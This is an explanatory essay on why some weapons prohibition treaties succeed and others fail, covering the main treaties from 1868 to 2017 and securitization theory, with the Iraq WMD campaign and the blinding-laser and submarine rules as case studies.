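# Securitization and the prohibition of weapons: why some treaty bans succeed and others fail

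## What counts as banning a weapon, and which weapons have been banned?

A prohibition treaty forbids a kind of weapon outright. Since 1868, states have made such treaties against exploding bullets, poison gas, biological weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and, in 2017, nuclear weapons. Some of these bans are so widely accepted that hardly any government would admit to breaking them. The nuclear ban binds only states that have no nuclear weapons, and other proposed bans have never produced a treaty.

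Explanations for why some bans succeed and others fail usually start from the weapon's military value, how easy it is to define and check for, the campaigners' skill, or the great powers' consent. Another explanation comes from securitization theory, a branch of international relations that studies how an issue comes to be accepted as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. The theory gives no simple prediction for weapons, because a government can present the same weapon as a danger to humanity or as its own best protection. The question is topical again because of calls for treaties against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and against superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks.

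### What a treaty can forbid

In ordinary speech "ban" covers several kinds of rule that differ a good deal in what they demand.

Under a ban on use, a state may build and store a weapon but may not use it in war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, the standard example, forbids the use of poisonous gases and of "bacteriological methods of warfare". But, as Lena Trabucco notes in an essay for the Hoover Institution, it did not restrict stockpiling or transfer, and many states signed with hefty reservations. The usual reservation preserved the right to respond to a gas attack with gas, so those states had in effect promised only not to use gas first.

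A ban on possession targets stockpiles. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or hold biological weapons and obliges them to destroy any they have. It contains no express ban on use. Docherty (2010), in *Ending Civilian Suffering*, presumes that the drafters saw no need for one because the 1925 Geneva Protocol already covered use. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids both possession and use. Banning possession makes a large practical difference because a government that keeps its stockpile can quickly decide to use it, while one that has destroyed its stockpile must first rebuild, which takes time and which others may notice.

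Numerical limits let both sides keep a weapon but cap how many they have. New START, the last such agreement between the United States and Russia, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. It expired in February 2026 without a successor. Strategic arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

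Non-proliferation rules restrict who may have a weapon. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967, including France, promise to negotiate towards disarmament but may keep their arsenals in the meantime. All other parties, including Germany, give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons.

Finally, a treaty can leave a weapon legal but restrict how soldiers use it. In 1980, states agreed on a rule for incendiary weapons that depends on how the weapons are delivered, not on the burns they cause. Armed forces may not drop them from the air on populated areas, but may launch them from the ground if they take precautions to limit harm to civilians (Petrova 2025, *Humanitarian Arms Control I*).

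Only bans on use and on possession are prohibitions in the strict sense, and the most thorough treaties combine both. A party to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 may not use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer anti-personnel mines, or help anyone else to do so. The weaker kinds of rule are still relevant because negotiators often settle for them when they cannot get a prohibition.

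### Two older rules of the law of war

Most prohibitions draw on two general rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. Both appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, though the ideas behind them are older.

One rule in Article 35 protects soldiers by forbidding weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The reasoning goes back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced explosive or inflammable projectiles under 400 grams. An ordinary bullet is enough to take a soldier out of the fight, so one that bursts inside him makes the wound worse, or death certain, for no military gain. At The Hague in 1899, states applied the same reasoning to poisoned weapons and to bullets that expand in the body.

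The other rule protects civilians. Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one. It also forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". States first wrote this down as a general principle in 1977, but they had applied a similar principle in 1907, when they agreed that unanchored sea mines must become harmless within an hour because they were worried about merchant ships and fishermen.

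The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of this law, considers both rules customary law that binds every state, whatever treaties it has signed. But neither rule names a particular weapon, so lawyers must judge case by case, and Petrova notes that governments often differ over what counts as unnecessary suffering or disproportionate harm. Both rules also require weighing harm against military gain, so a government that values a weapon can conclude, perhaps sincerely, that the weapon is lawful. Article 36 obliges states to review each new weapon for legality, but every state conducts its own review. A prohibition treaty settles the question for one kind of weapon, at least among the parties, because they agree in advance that no military advantage in a particular situation will justify using it.

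Most of the bans rest on one of the two rules. The bans on expanding bullets and on fragments that X-rays cannot detect rest on the rule against unnecessary suffering, while those on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions rest on the rule against indiscriminate harm. Gas fell under both rules, and the 1925 protocol aimed to protect both soldiers and civilians.

### How weapons get their categories

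Diplomats sort weapons into families, and a weapon's family often determines which forum deals with it and how much alarm it causes. The best-known family is "weapons of mass destruction". In 1948 the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments defined these as atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. The commission drew this line to settle its own agenda, since a separate body, the Atomic Energy Commission, dealt with weapons of mass destruction.

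The number of people a weapon has killed does not determine whether it is on the resulting list. The American fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people, comparable to the toll at Hiroshima, yet incendiary bombs count as conventional weapons. Docherty quotes a different definition that the United States military has used, which is based on effects and covers weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties". Incendiary bombs would seem to meet it when used in a large enough raid.

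Among conventional weapons the comparable label is "inhumane". The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, often called the Inhumane Weapons Convention, applies by its full title to weapons that "may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". The words "may be deemed" reflect the procedure, in which a weapon enters the category when the parties agree by consensus to put it there, in a protocol attached to the convention. In the 1970s Sweden and a group of neutral and non-aligned states wanted the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions to ban a range of conventional weapons. The major powers blocked this, and separate talks then produced the CCW, with three modest protocols.

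Definitions inside a treaty involve the same kind of choice. The Mine Ban Treaty covers mines that explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. It does not cover mines that a soldier sets off by radio or mines built to destroy vehicles, even if the anti-vehicle mine has a device that detonates when somebody tries to lift it. Petrova reads the exclusion of anti-vehicle mines as the drafters' one concession to military needs. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly allows police to use tear gas on a crowd but forbids soldiers to use the same chemical as a method of warfare.

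The categories are not arbitrary, since nerve agents, pathogens and nuclear explosives have technical properties that rifles lack. But these properties leave room for choice in how weapons are classified, and people who want a ban know this. Campaigners against landmines, for example, called the mines "weapons of mass destruction in slow motion".

Docherty, a lawyer who took part in the process that produced the cluster munitions treaty, sorts treaties by purpose. She classes the biological and chemical conventions as security disarmament because, she argues, states mainly wanted to remove a threat to themselves. She classes the mine and cluster munitions treaties as humanitarian disarmament because they aim to end the suffering of civilians, and they add duties to clear contaminated land and help victims. She treats the CCW as a hybrid of the two. She notes that the categories overlap, since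 a security treaty can spare civilians and a humanitarian one can make states safer. Still, if she is broadly right, states have banned weapons both with and without claims that those weapons threatened them.

### The main prohibitions

Figures for treaty membership vary depending on whether they include states that have signed but not ratified. A state that signs a treaty declares its intention to join, and takes on the full obligations only when it ratifies. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) lists 124 member countries, of which 112 are parties and 12 have only signed. For the nuclear ban treaty, UA.News lists 75 parties and another 26 states that have only signed.

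The table below counts only parties. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) gives the figure for the mine treaty, and Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, an Agence France-Presse report, names states outside it. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, lists the parties to the chemical convention and the states outside it. The figure for the biological convention comes from the United Nations' *On 50-Year Mark, Secretary-General Urges 9 States to Join Biological Weapons Convention*, published in March 2025. Numbers for the 1899, 1925 and 1980 agreements are approximate.

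| Year | Treaty | What it forbids | Parties | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Hague Declarations | Projectiles whose sole object is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases; expanding bullets; for five years, explosives launched from balloons | A few dozen | United States (gas and bullets) |
| 1925 | Geneva Protocol | Use in war of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods | About 145 | No major military power |
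| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological and toxin weapons | 188 | Nine states, among them Israel and Egypt |
| 1980 | CCW | Weapons that injure by fragments X-rays cannot detect; since 1995, blinding laser weapons; restrictions on mines and incendiaries | Nearly 130, fewer for some protocols | Iran, North Korea |
| 1993 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons | 193 | Israel (signed only), Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan |
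| 1997 | Mine Ban Treaty | All use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines | 162 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
| 2008 | Convention on Cluster Munitions | All use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions | 112 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Ukraine |
| 2017 | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Development, testing, production, possession, use and threat of use | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

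### Four meanings of success

The success of these treaties can be judged by at least four tests: adoption, membership, behaviour and wartime restraint. The same treaty can pass some of these tests and fail others.

A ban is adopted when negotiators agree on a text and states bring it into force. Many proposals are never adopted, but adoption is little evidence of what happens afterwards. After 1899, for example, many colonial powers held that the ban on expanding bullets applied only to wars among European nations, according to Trabucco's Hoover Institution essay.

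The test of membership is whether the states that matter have joined, meaning those that possess the weapon, make it, or would probably use it in a war. The total number of members can mislead. Some of the biggest former producers of mines, including Italy, France and the United Kingdom, joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but the largest military powers stayed out. The nuclear ban is the extreme case. *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026), an article in the Russian daily Kommersant, reported that none of the nine nuclear-armed states planned to attend the treaty's first review conference, which opened on 30 November 2026. The treaty's own scientific advisers put the world's stock at about 12,200 warheads and ruled out growth in only one of the nine arsenals, Israel's.

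A ban changes behaviour when states do something they would not otherwise have done, such as scrapping stocks or closing production lines. A state can comply with a ban without changing its behaviour. Kommersant reports that none of the 101 states that signed the nuclear ban is in breach of it, but none of them had a bomb to give up. A treaty may also influence states outside it. Petrova reports that, apart from a single mine in Afghanistan, the United States in practice observed the ban on using and transferring anti-personnel mines from 1997 until November 2024, when it decided to send some to Ukraine. She credits stigma, the shared judgement that a weapon is unacceptable whatever its use. That is plausible, although American forces may also have had little need for minefields in the wars they fought in those years.

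The strongest evidence of changed behaviour is that states have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines since the Mine Ban Treaty, and that of the more than 50 countries that once made them, 12 remained producers in 2023. Casualty figures are harder to use because they were not collected in the same way. The figure for the 1990s, 26,000 people killed or injured a year, is a rough estimate. The campaign's monitoring report recorded at least 6,929 in 2025, but that is a count of known cases and includes victims of other explosive remnants of war.

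Wartime restraint is the hardest test because banned weapons look most useful in war. The chemical weapons ban has done well on the other three tests, and its parties have destroyed their declared stockpiles. Yet in November 2026 the British government accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Britain is not a neutral source, and it was still asking the convention's inspectorate for an independent finding of responsibility.

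The cluster munitions ban appears to have a better compliance record. Human Rights Watch knows of no confirmed use by any party since states adopted the convention in 2008. Selection must explain part of this, since the governments that used these weapons in 2025 and 2026, including Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Thailand, had never joined. Lithuania had joined, but it left in March 2025 even though it was not at war.

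War has strained the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in two ways. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* explains that a party must give six months' notice to leave and cannot leave during an armed conflict. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which border Russia and were at peace, withdrew lawfully in 2025 and 2026. Ukraine was at war and could not withdraw. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty, which Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the campaign for the ban, regards as unlawful. Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used new anti-personnel mines, dropping some of them from drones.

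## What does it mean to securitize a weapon?

The governments that left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026 argued that their armies might need mines against a Russian attack. The campaigners who won the treaty in 1997 had presented the same mines as a danger to civilians everywhere. Researchers who use securitization theory study claims like these without judging whether the danger is real.

Securitization theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. In the 1980s most writers on security treated threats as facts that exist before anyone talks about them. Traditionalists focused mainly on military threats, while their critics wanted to add pollution, poverty and much else. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver argued against both camps that "security" is also something people do with words. He took the idea from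 the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had noticed that some sentences perform an act instead of describing one. A priest who says "I pronounce you husband and wife" marries the couple, provided that he has the authority and that this is their wedding. Without these conditions the sentence fails to marry them, but it still isn't false. Wæver argued that an official who calls a development a security problem also performs an act, by claiming "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it".

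### From a claim to an emergency

In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned this idea into a research procedure. A securitizing actor, usually a political leader but sometimes an army, a party or a pressure group, asserts that a threat will destroy a referent object unless people deal with the threat before anything else. The referent object is something with a recognised claim to survive, such as a state or a nation. This assertion is a securitizing move. If an audience accepts it, the actor can take extraordinary measures, such as censoring the press or detaining people without trial, which break rules that would normally bind a government.

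The issue counts as securitized only once the audience has accepted the claim. By the 1998 book's standard, quoted in Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka's survey *'Securitization' revisited*, the claim need only "gain enough resonance" for emergency measures to become legitimate, whether or not the government takes them. A country could therefore securitize a weapon, as the theory defines it, without any treaty or arms programme following.

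The book also lists "facilitating conditions", which make acceptance more likely but do not guarantee it. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) summarizes them. The claim has to follow the "grammar of security", presenting the issue as an urgent matter of survival that comes before all others. It also helps if the speaker has authority with the audience and if the alleged threat has features that people already associate with danger. Weapons meet this last condition more easily than, say, migration or a trade deficit, because their makers design them to do harm.

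### Iraq, 2002–03

The American and British case for war against Iraq contains all of these steps. The main securitizing actors were President George W. Bush and his senior officials, and their theme was Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Oren and Solomon (2015), in *WMD, WMD, WMD*, document how often the administration used the phrase. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said it 13 times in one television appearance in September 2002. Bush said it eight times in a 26-minute speech the following month, and Secretary of State Colin Powell said it 17 times in his address to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003. A White House group that included several communications specialists was behind the campaign, and its task was to win public support for a war.

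The referent object was primarily the United States. John Kerry, a Democratic senator, said he would vote to authorise war because such weapons in Saddam Hussein's hands were "a grave threat, to our security". The facilitating conditions were good. President Bush spoke with unusual authority a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The alleged threat was also believable, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and the Security Council had ordered it to give up its weapons of mass destruction in 1991. Oren and Solomon also accept that Bush drew on an older consensus in American foreign policy, which defined Saddam Hussein as the problem and his overthrow as the solution.

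The move succeeded at home. Most Americans came to believe that Iraq had usable weapons of mass destruction, and Congress authorised the use of force in October 2002. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, made a similar case with more mixed results. Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, divides the British decision into two stages. In the "stage of identification", an audience judges whether the issue is a security matter, and the general public can give a leader moral support. In the "stage of mobilization", an audience judges whether the extraordinary means are acceptable, and Roe thinks Parliament's formal support is more crucial at this stage. Blair lacked public support but won the vote in Parliament, and Britain joined the invasion.

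Other audiences refused. The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, declined to present Iraq as a threat that required war. *To Securitize or Not to Securitize* (2024), a conference paper that compares him with Blair, traces the different outcomes in the two countries to the leaders' individual choices. At the Security Council, the United States and Britain sought a resolution that would clear the way for war, dropped it when they could not find the votes, and invaded anyway in March 2003.

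So an important audience's refusal did not stop the extraordinary measure, because the decisive audience for a war was at home. A prohibition treaty needs the consent of many governments, some of which will see the weapon quite differently, and then in most countries a further decision to ratify. A claim persuasive enough to start a war may therefore be much too weak to produce a ban.

Inspectors found no weapons stockpiles in Iraq after the invasion. In the theory's terms, the securitizing move had still succeeded, because a move succeeds when its audience accepts the claim, whether or not the claim is true. The theory can therefore help explain why governments act on a threat, but judging whether they were right to act requires other evidence.

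### The same weapon as threat and as protection

In September 2002 Dick Gephardt, who led the Democrats in the House of Representatives, told Bush that the issue was "weapons of mass destruction getting in the wrong hands". The United States and Britain had nuclear weapons themselves and regarded them as protection. They securitized Iraq's possession of such weapons, and the measure that followed was a war to disarm that one country.

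Weapons pose a special difficulty because a government can answer a weapon with the same weapon, which it cannot do with a threat such as a flood. The remedy therefore depends largely on what the speaker claims. If the speaker says the weapon endangers everybody, whoever holds it, the natural remedy is a prohibition. If the speaker says only the enemy's weapon is dangerous, the remedy may be to disarm the enemy, as in Iraq, or to build a matching arsenal. A government may also claim that going without the weapon puts the country at risk, which is roughly how the states on Russia's border justified leaving the mine treaty.

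Making people more afraid of a weapon can lead them to support a ban or to want the weapon for their own country. The more destructive a weapon is, the easier it is to argue that it endangers everybody, but also that a country would be unsafe if only its enemies had it. A campaigner who convinces a defence ministry that a new weapon could decide the next war has given the ministry a reason to want it.

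Wæver's account suggests that the case for arming is usually easier to make than the case for a ban. He holds that "security" got its meaning from war, in which one side tries to impose its will on another, and that people still associate the word with an outside threat and a defence provided by the state. This was one of his reasons for doubting that environmental problems should be treated as security issues, since pollution is generally unintentional. Weapons fit the concept much better, but as instruments of a hostile will, to which the obvious response is defence. Someone who wants a ban therefore has to persuade the audience that the weapon is dangerous even in friendly hands.

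Governments that own a weapon have a reason to avoid the broader claim that it is intolerable in anyone's hands. E-International Relations' *Review* of Faye Donnelly's book on securitization and the Iraq War describes a security claim as both an opportunity to act and a set of rules that the speaker must then follow to stay legitimate. The broader claim would make these governments' own stockpiles hard to explain, while a claim about "the wrong hands" would not.

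National securitization, which treats the issue as a threat to one's own state, can favour a ban as well as arming. Docherty thinks that states agreed to the biological and chemical conventions mainly to remove a threat to themselves. A government can sensibly conclude that it is safer if nobody has a weapon than if everybody does, and it will then support a ban if it expects its rivals to comply.

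### Threats to humanity and ways out of an emergency

The early theory concentrated on states and nations, which readily see one another as threats. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) extended it to larger referent objects, such as a civilization or humanity. They call securitization above the level of the state "macrosecuritization". In the Cold War, the clearest case, each bloc claimed to be defending a whole way of life, and governments fitted their local conflicts into the larger one. Buzan and Wæver call such a set of connected securitizations a "security constellation".

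A referent object larger than the state does not in itself favour disarmament, since both blocs armed heavily in the name of their way of life. Humanity as a whole is more promising because it has no outside enemy to arm against. But Buzan and Wæver note that the Copenhagen School had always thought it hard to find audiences for claims on this scale. No parliament votes on behalf of humanity, so advocates have to convince national audiences one by one, and each audience also hears its own government's claims about national survival. Nathan Sears later gave the name "macrosecuritization failure" to cases in which states do too little in response to a credible warning of this kind.

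Wæver thought there was often too much security rather than too little. He developed the theory by studying Europe during the Cold War, when communist governments in the East could treat almost any contact with the West as a threat to their survival and suppress it. Western supporters of détente, including the West German chancellor Willy Brandt, reasoned that these governments would have fewer excuses for repression if they felt less threatened. Wæver uses the term "desecuritization" for moving an issue back into ordinary politics, and his slogan for it was "less security, more politics!" He thinks détente softened the Eastern regimes and so helped make the revolutions of 1989 possible.

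Desecuritization could help or hinder a ban. A government that no longer considers a weapon vital to its survival can bargain over it much as it would over tariffs. But a public that has stopped worrying about a weapon is unlikely to press for a treaty.

In a 2005 study of British policy towards Africa, Rita Abrahamsen objected to the sharp line between normal politics and emergency. In her view, issues move gradually along a continuum from normal politics through worry and risk to existential threat, and many never become existential threats. This continuum fits some weapons better than the sharp line does. Hardly anybody claimed that landmines could destroy a state, yet many governments stopped regarding them as ordinary military equipment, and scholars disagree about whether to call that securitization. But if any rise in concern counts as a degree of securitization, it is hard to name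 a ban that happened without it.

Wæver is wary of securitization because it lets leaders escape the rules that normally restrain them. Rita Floyd has argued since 2007 that it can be good or bad, depending on its results. *When is securitization morally required*, from her later work on ethics, weighs the harm that securitization prevents against the harm it causes, using the evidence available at the time. On this view, an alarming campaign that led to an effective ban while causing little harm could be justified, even though the same kind of rhetoric preceded the invasion of Iraq. This judgement depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which is very uncertain for weapons that nobody was then using in war.

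### Criticisms and replies

The theory depends most on the audience, which critics also consider its vaguest part. The 1998 book gives little guidance on who the audience is or how a researcher can tell that it has accepted a claim. Stritzel adds that people in dictatorships may stay silent out of fear, so it is unclear what their acceptance would mean. This is a problem for the study of bans because some of the great powers whose consent matters are not democracies.

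One reply is to divide the audience up. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations of a convincing claim. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement empowers somebody to act, and Roe's work on Parliament does this for Britain. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) likewise want researchers to establish which audiences a speaker must persuade and why others are dispensable. This approach works well where a constitution specifies who has to vote but less well for humanity, and Buzan and Wæver have conceded that the relevant audiences are very difficult to identify.

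Vague criteria can also lead to circular explanations. Some researchers treat a change of policy as evidence that an audience has accepted a claim. They cannot then use that acceptance to explain the change, because the change is their only evidence of it. The statement in Wæver's chapter that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so" carries a similar risk. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring acceptance separately, before the policy changes, for instance through votes, opinion polls or what officials wrote in private.

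Oren and Solomon instead measure how often a phrase is repeated. They argue that audiences accept a threat less by weighing arguments than by joining in the repetition, as a crowd sings along at a concert. *The New York Times* printed "weapons of mass destruction" in 60 articles in 2000 and in 524 in 2002. It averaged 27 such articles a month in the seven months before the campaign of September 2002, and about 100 a month from then until the invasion. On this account, even opponents of the war helped to securitize Iraq whenever they used the phrase. The counts are good evidence that the subject had taken over public debate, but weaker evidence that audiences accepted the threat, because the measure counts objections as agreement and so can hardly ever detect a refusal.

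Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka find that the literature concentrates largely on successful securitizations, which makes it hard to say what distinguishes them from failures. The theory does allow for failure. Wæver describes 1989 as a failed speech act, when the ruling circles in Eastern Europe lost confidence in their own calls to restore order and nobody was willing to issue the next one. Comparing Britain with Germany over Iraq helps, but Schröder did not attempt securitization, so we learn little from his case about why attempts fail. For weapons, the most useful comparisons would include campaigns that warned of a threat to survival but got no treaty.

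The last major criticism is that the theory puts too much weight on speech. Stritzel finds two incompatible ideas in the theory, one that the words themselves create the emergency, and another that a speaker and an audience negotiate over it in a setting that already gives some people more authority than others. Didier Bigo, who studies the policing of migration, argues that security often arises from the routine work of police officers and border guards, without any dramatic announcement. Something similar seems likely for weapons. Once an army has bought a weapon, trained with it and written it into its war plans, officials may treat it as indispensable without anyone making a speech.

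Thierry Balzacq's version of the theory is the best-known attempt to meet this criticism. He argues that the result of a securitizing move depends on the context, the audience's existing outlook and the relative power of speaker and listener. He also studies instruments, such as the European Union's police and border databases, whose daily use can turn people into security problems. This version accounts better for Iraq, where the same claim was received very differently in Washington and Berlin. But "context" can cover almost anything, and Balzacq and his co-authors admit that most such studies classify the parts of the context without showing which ones determined the result.

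Researchers also disagree about what counts as an extraordinary measure, and so about when a securitization has succeeded. The Copenhagen School pictured a leader who acts outside the law. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, points out that few securitizations today take this form. The question is even harder for treaties, since negotiating them is an ordinary part of diplomacy.

### Evidence against a securitization explanation of a ban

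If states banned a weapon because they had come to see it as a threat to survival, speakers should first have warned that survival was at stake. The governments whose consent the treaty needed should then have taken up the warning, making possible a ban they had resisted. Negotiating records cast doubt on this explanation if they show that delegates settled the main terms before the warning spread, or that they argued about wounds and legal precedent and barely mentioned survival. The 1980 ban on fragments that X-rays cannot detect is probably such a case, as it is hard to see whose survival these fragments could have threatened.

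Comparing states provides a further check. Governments that accepted the warning should have been more willing to join the treaty than those that did not. If joining depended instead on whether a state had a use for the weapon, military value would explain the result better.

The content of the treaty matters too. Governments sign treaties routinely, so a signature is weak evidence that they treated the weapon as an emergency. Accepting something they normally refuse, such as foreign inspectors at their military sites, would be stronger evidence. If they made no such concession, alarming speeches at the time may have had little to do with the outcome.

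If many governments regarded a weapon as a threat to survival and still did not ban it, that would show that securitization is not enough to produce a ban, though it might still help when other conditions are present. For any of these tests to be fair, researchers have to say beforehand which audience they think was decisive. Otherwise, if one audience rejected the claim that a weapon is such a threat, they can always point to another that accepted it.

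## Which features of a weapon make it easier or harder to ban?

Many lawyers and military analysts explain bans by the weapon's features, not by threats to survival. They ask how much the weapon helps an army win, what injuries it causes and whether a treaty can define it. If these features determine whether a ban succeeds, securitizing the weapon should matter little.

### Three lists of conditions

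In 2015 two American legal scholars separately studied past attempts to ban weapons to find what the successful ones had in common. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, names six criteria. He thinks effectiveness may be the most important. It includes the power to win a war and "access", the ability to reach enemies whom other weapons cannot. Incendiary weapons can reach soldiers inside bunkers, and Watts thinks this is a large part of why armies are still allowed to use them against combatants despite intense campaigns to outlaw them. His other criteria are novelty, deployment (how far armies have built the weapon into their operations), medical compatibility (whether field hospitals can treat the wounds), disruptiveness (whether the weapon upsets the existing order of power) and notoriety (how strongly the public disapproves).

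*The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) identifies eight factors that contribute to a successful ban, which it defines as one that states adopt and that then limits the weapon's use. Four of them concern the weapon itself: whether it causes unnecessary suffering, strikes indiscriminately, is ineffective, or has a substitute that does the same job. The other four are a clear and narrow prohibition, earlier rules on similar weapons, public concern, and commitment from enough of the states that matter.

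*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) builds on both lists and groups the factors under desirability and feasibility. Control is desirable when a weapon's perceived horribleness outweighs its military value. It is feasible when states can agree on a clear line, their forces can comply with it in practice, each state can check that the others comply, and few states need to take part. Control is most likely to succeed when it is both. The model has no units or formula, so anyone who applies it has to judge each factor case by case.

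| Feature | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| High military value | Makes regulation harder | Makes a ban harder, above all if the weapon has no substitute | Makes control less desirable |
| Cruel injuries | Help if doctors cannot readily treat them | Help mainly by arousing the public | Make control more desirable |
| Newness | Mixed record | Not among the eight | Helps in some ways, hinders in others |
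| Wide deployment | Hinders bans more than limits on use | Not among the eight | Makes states reluctant |
| Upsetting the balance of power | Strong sign of failure | Not among the eight | Makes control more desirable |
| Public disapproval | Helps | Helps, but is far from decisive | Not a separate factor |
| Clear rule | Outside his criteria | Helps, especially if narrow | Essential |
| Number of states | Outside his criteria | More supporters help, if they include users and producers | Control is easier if few need to agree |

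All three studies give military value a large role. Scharre and Lamberth write that Watts and Crootof both rank it first. Watts does, but Crootof declines to weigh her factors against one another and calls the commitment of states the best indicator of success. That is hard to dispute but explains little, because it leaves open why states commit to some bans and refuse others.

The lists disagree more sharply about disruptive weapons. Watts's oldest example is the crossbow, which let a commoner kill an armoured knight after a little training. A Church council forbade its use against Christians in 1139, but it was in widespread use by the end of the century. Watts concludes that disruptive weapons resist regulation, while Scharre and Lamberth count disruptiveness among the reasons states want control. They can both be right, because the powers that a new weapon threatens propose to ban it,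 and the weaker side, which has the most to gain from it, refuses.

Sources also conflict on whether novelty makes a weapon easier or harder to ban. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, merged her list with Watts's into twelve conditions, one of which is that the weapon "is not novel", so that states understand its effects and can compare it with others. But Watts, drawing on the historian Robert O'Connell, had reported that armies readily accept weapons that descend from familiar ones, as the missile does from the catapult shot, and tend to suppress weapons that don't. The effect of familiarity probably depends on what the weapon resembles, since a resemblance to poison helps those campaigning for a ban, while a resemblance to the rifle helps armies that want to keep the weapon.

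### Blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, part of the CCW, fits the lists better than almost any other ban. In the 1980s armies were developing lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and Sweden and Switzerland feared that someone would build one to blind soldiers. They began pressing for a ban in 1986, together with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In 1988 Sweden made a more modest proposal, which accepted lasers for range-finding and temporary flash effects, and even permanent blindness as a side effect of lawful uses. According to an American legal opinion reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, this proposal "met with no success" in Geneva or New York.

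For almost a decade governments dismissed blinding lasers as "science fiction", according to a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. Campaigners compared the injury to the blindness that gas caused in the First World War. In early 1995, manufacturers advertised two blinding lasers for sale. The United States Department of Defense reversed its position that year and cancelled its own research programme, and the parties to the CCW adopted the protocol at their next review conference.

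A ban on blinding lasers was desirable because states gave up very little. As Crootof points out, a laser that dazzles soldiers temporarily can often achieve the same military purpose, and American troops in Iraq later used such "dazzlers" on drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. A soldier who cannot see is out of the battle whether or not he later recovers his sight, so causing permanent blindness made the weapon more horrible but not much more useful.

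Few weapons have horrifying effects that can be separated so cleanly from their military value. A large bomb, for example, is both horrible and useful because of its blast. This gives campaigners a reason to focus on a particular injury, as they did with lasers, and to say less about survival.

The case of blinding lasers is more mixed on feasibility. The ban's scope was clear and narrow. Vice's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons* quotes the protocol as covering lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", which leaves armies free to attack sensors and optical sights. Compliance was easy because no army had yet deployed a blinding laser. Watts mentions reports that the United States Army was developing at least ten laser systems, but their main purpose seems to have been to disable optical equipment.

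The protocol's weak point is verification. It has no inspectors, and whether a laser is banned depends on what its designer intended, even though the same beam can dazzle at one distance and injure at a shorter one. Still, Crootof wrote twenty years later that no party had violated the protocol and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Either verification matters less when states have little interest in a weapon, or no war has yet properly tested the ban.

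The ban's narrowness has also drawn criticism. Crootof finds it "morally bizarre" that an army may use a laser to kill a soldier but not to blind him. A critic in Just Security adds that treatments for blindness are improving quickly, and that a ban on one technology can outlast the medical assumptions behind it.

### Submarines and the bombing of cities

Diplomats spent much longer on limits to submarines and aerial bombing, and both sets of limits collapsed in war. Submarines gave weaker navies a way to attack Britain's trade, so Britain repeatedly tried to have submarines abolished. Other naval powers refused, but in treaties of 1930 and 1936 they accepted a restriction on use, which barred a submarine from sinking a merchant ship until the people on board were in a place of safety.

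To obey the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning, a submarine had to surface and give up its concealment, its main protection. The merchant ship might be armed or might radio for help, and the submarine had no room for the merchant crew. Germany had already abandoned similar restraints in 1917. Germany and the United States had both accepted the written rule, but their submarines broke it in the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth treat this as a failure caused by inability to comply, since governments had promised something their submarines could do only at great risk.

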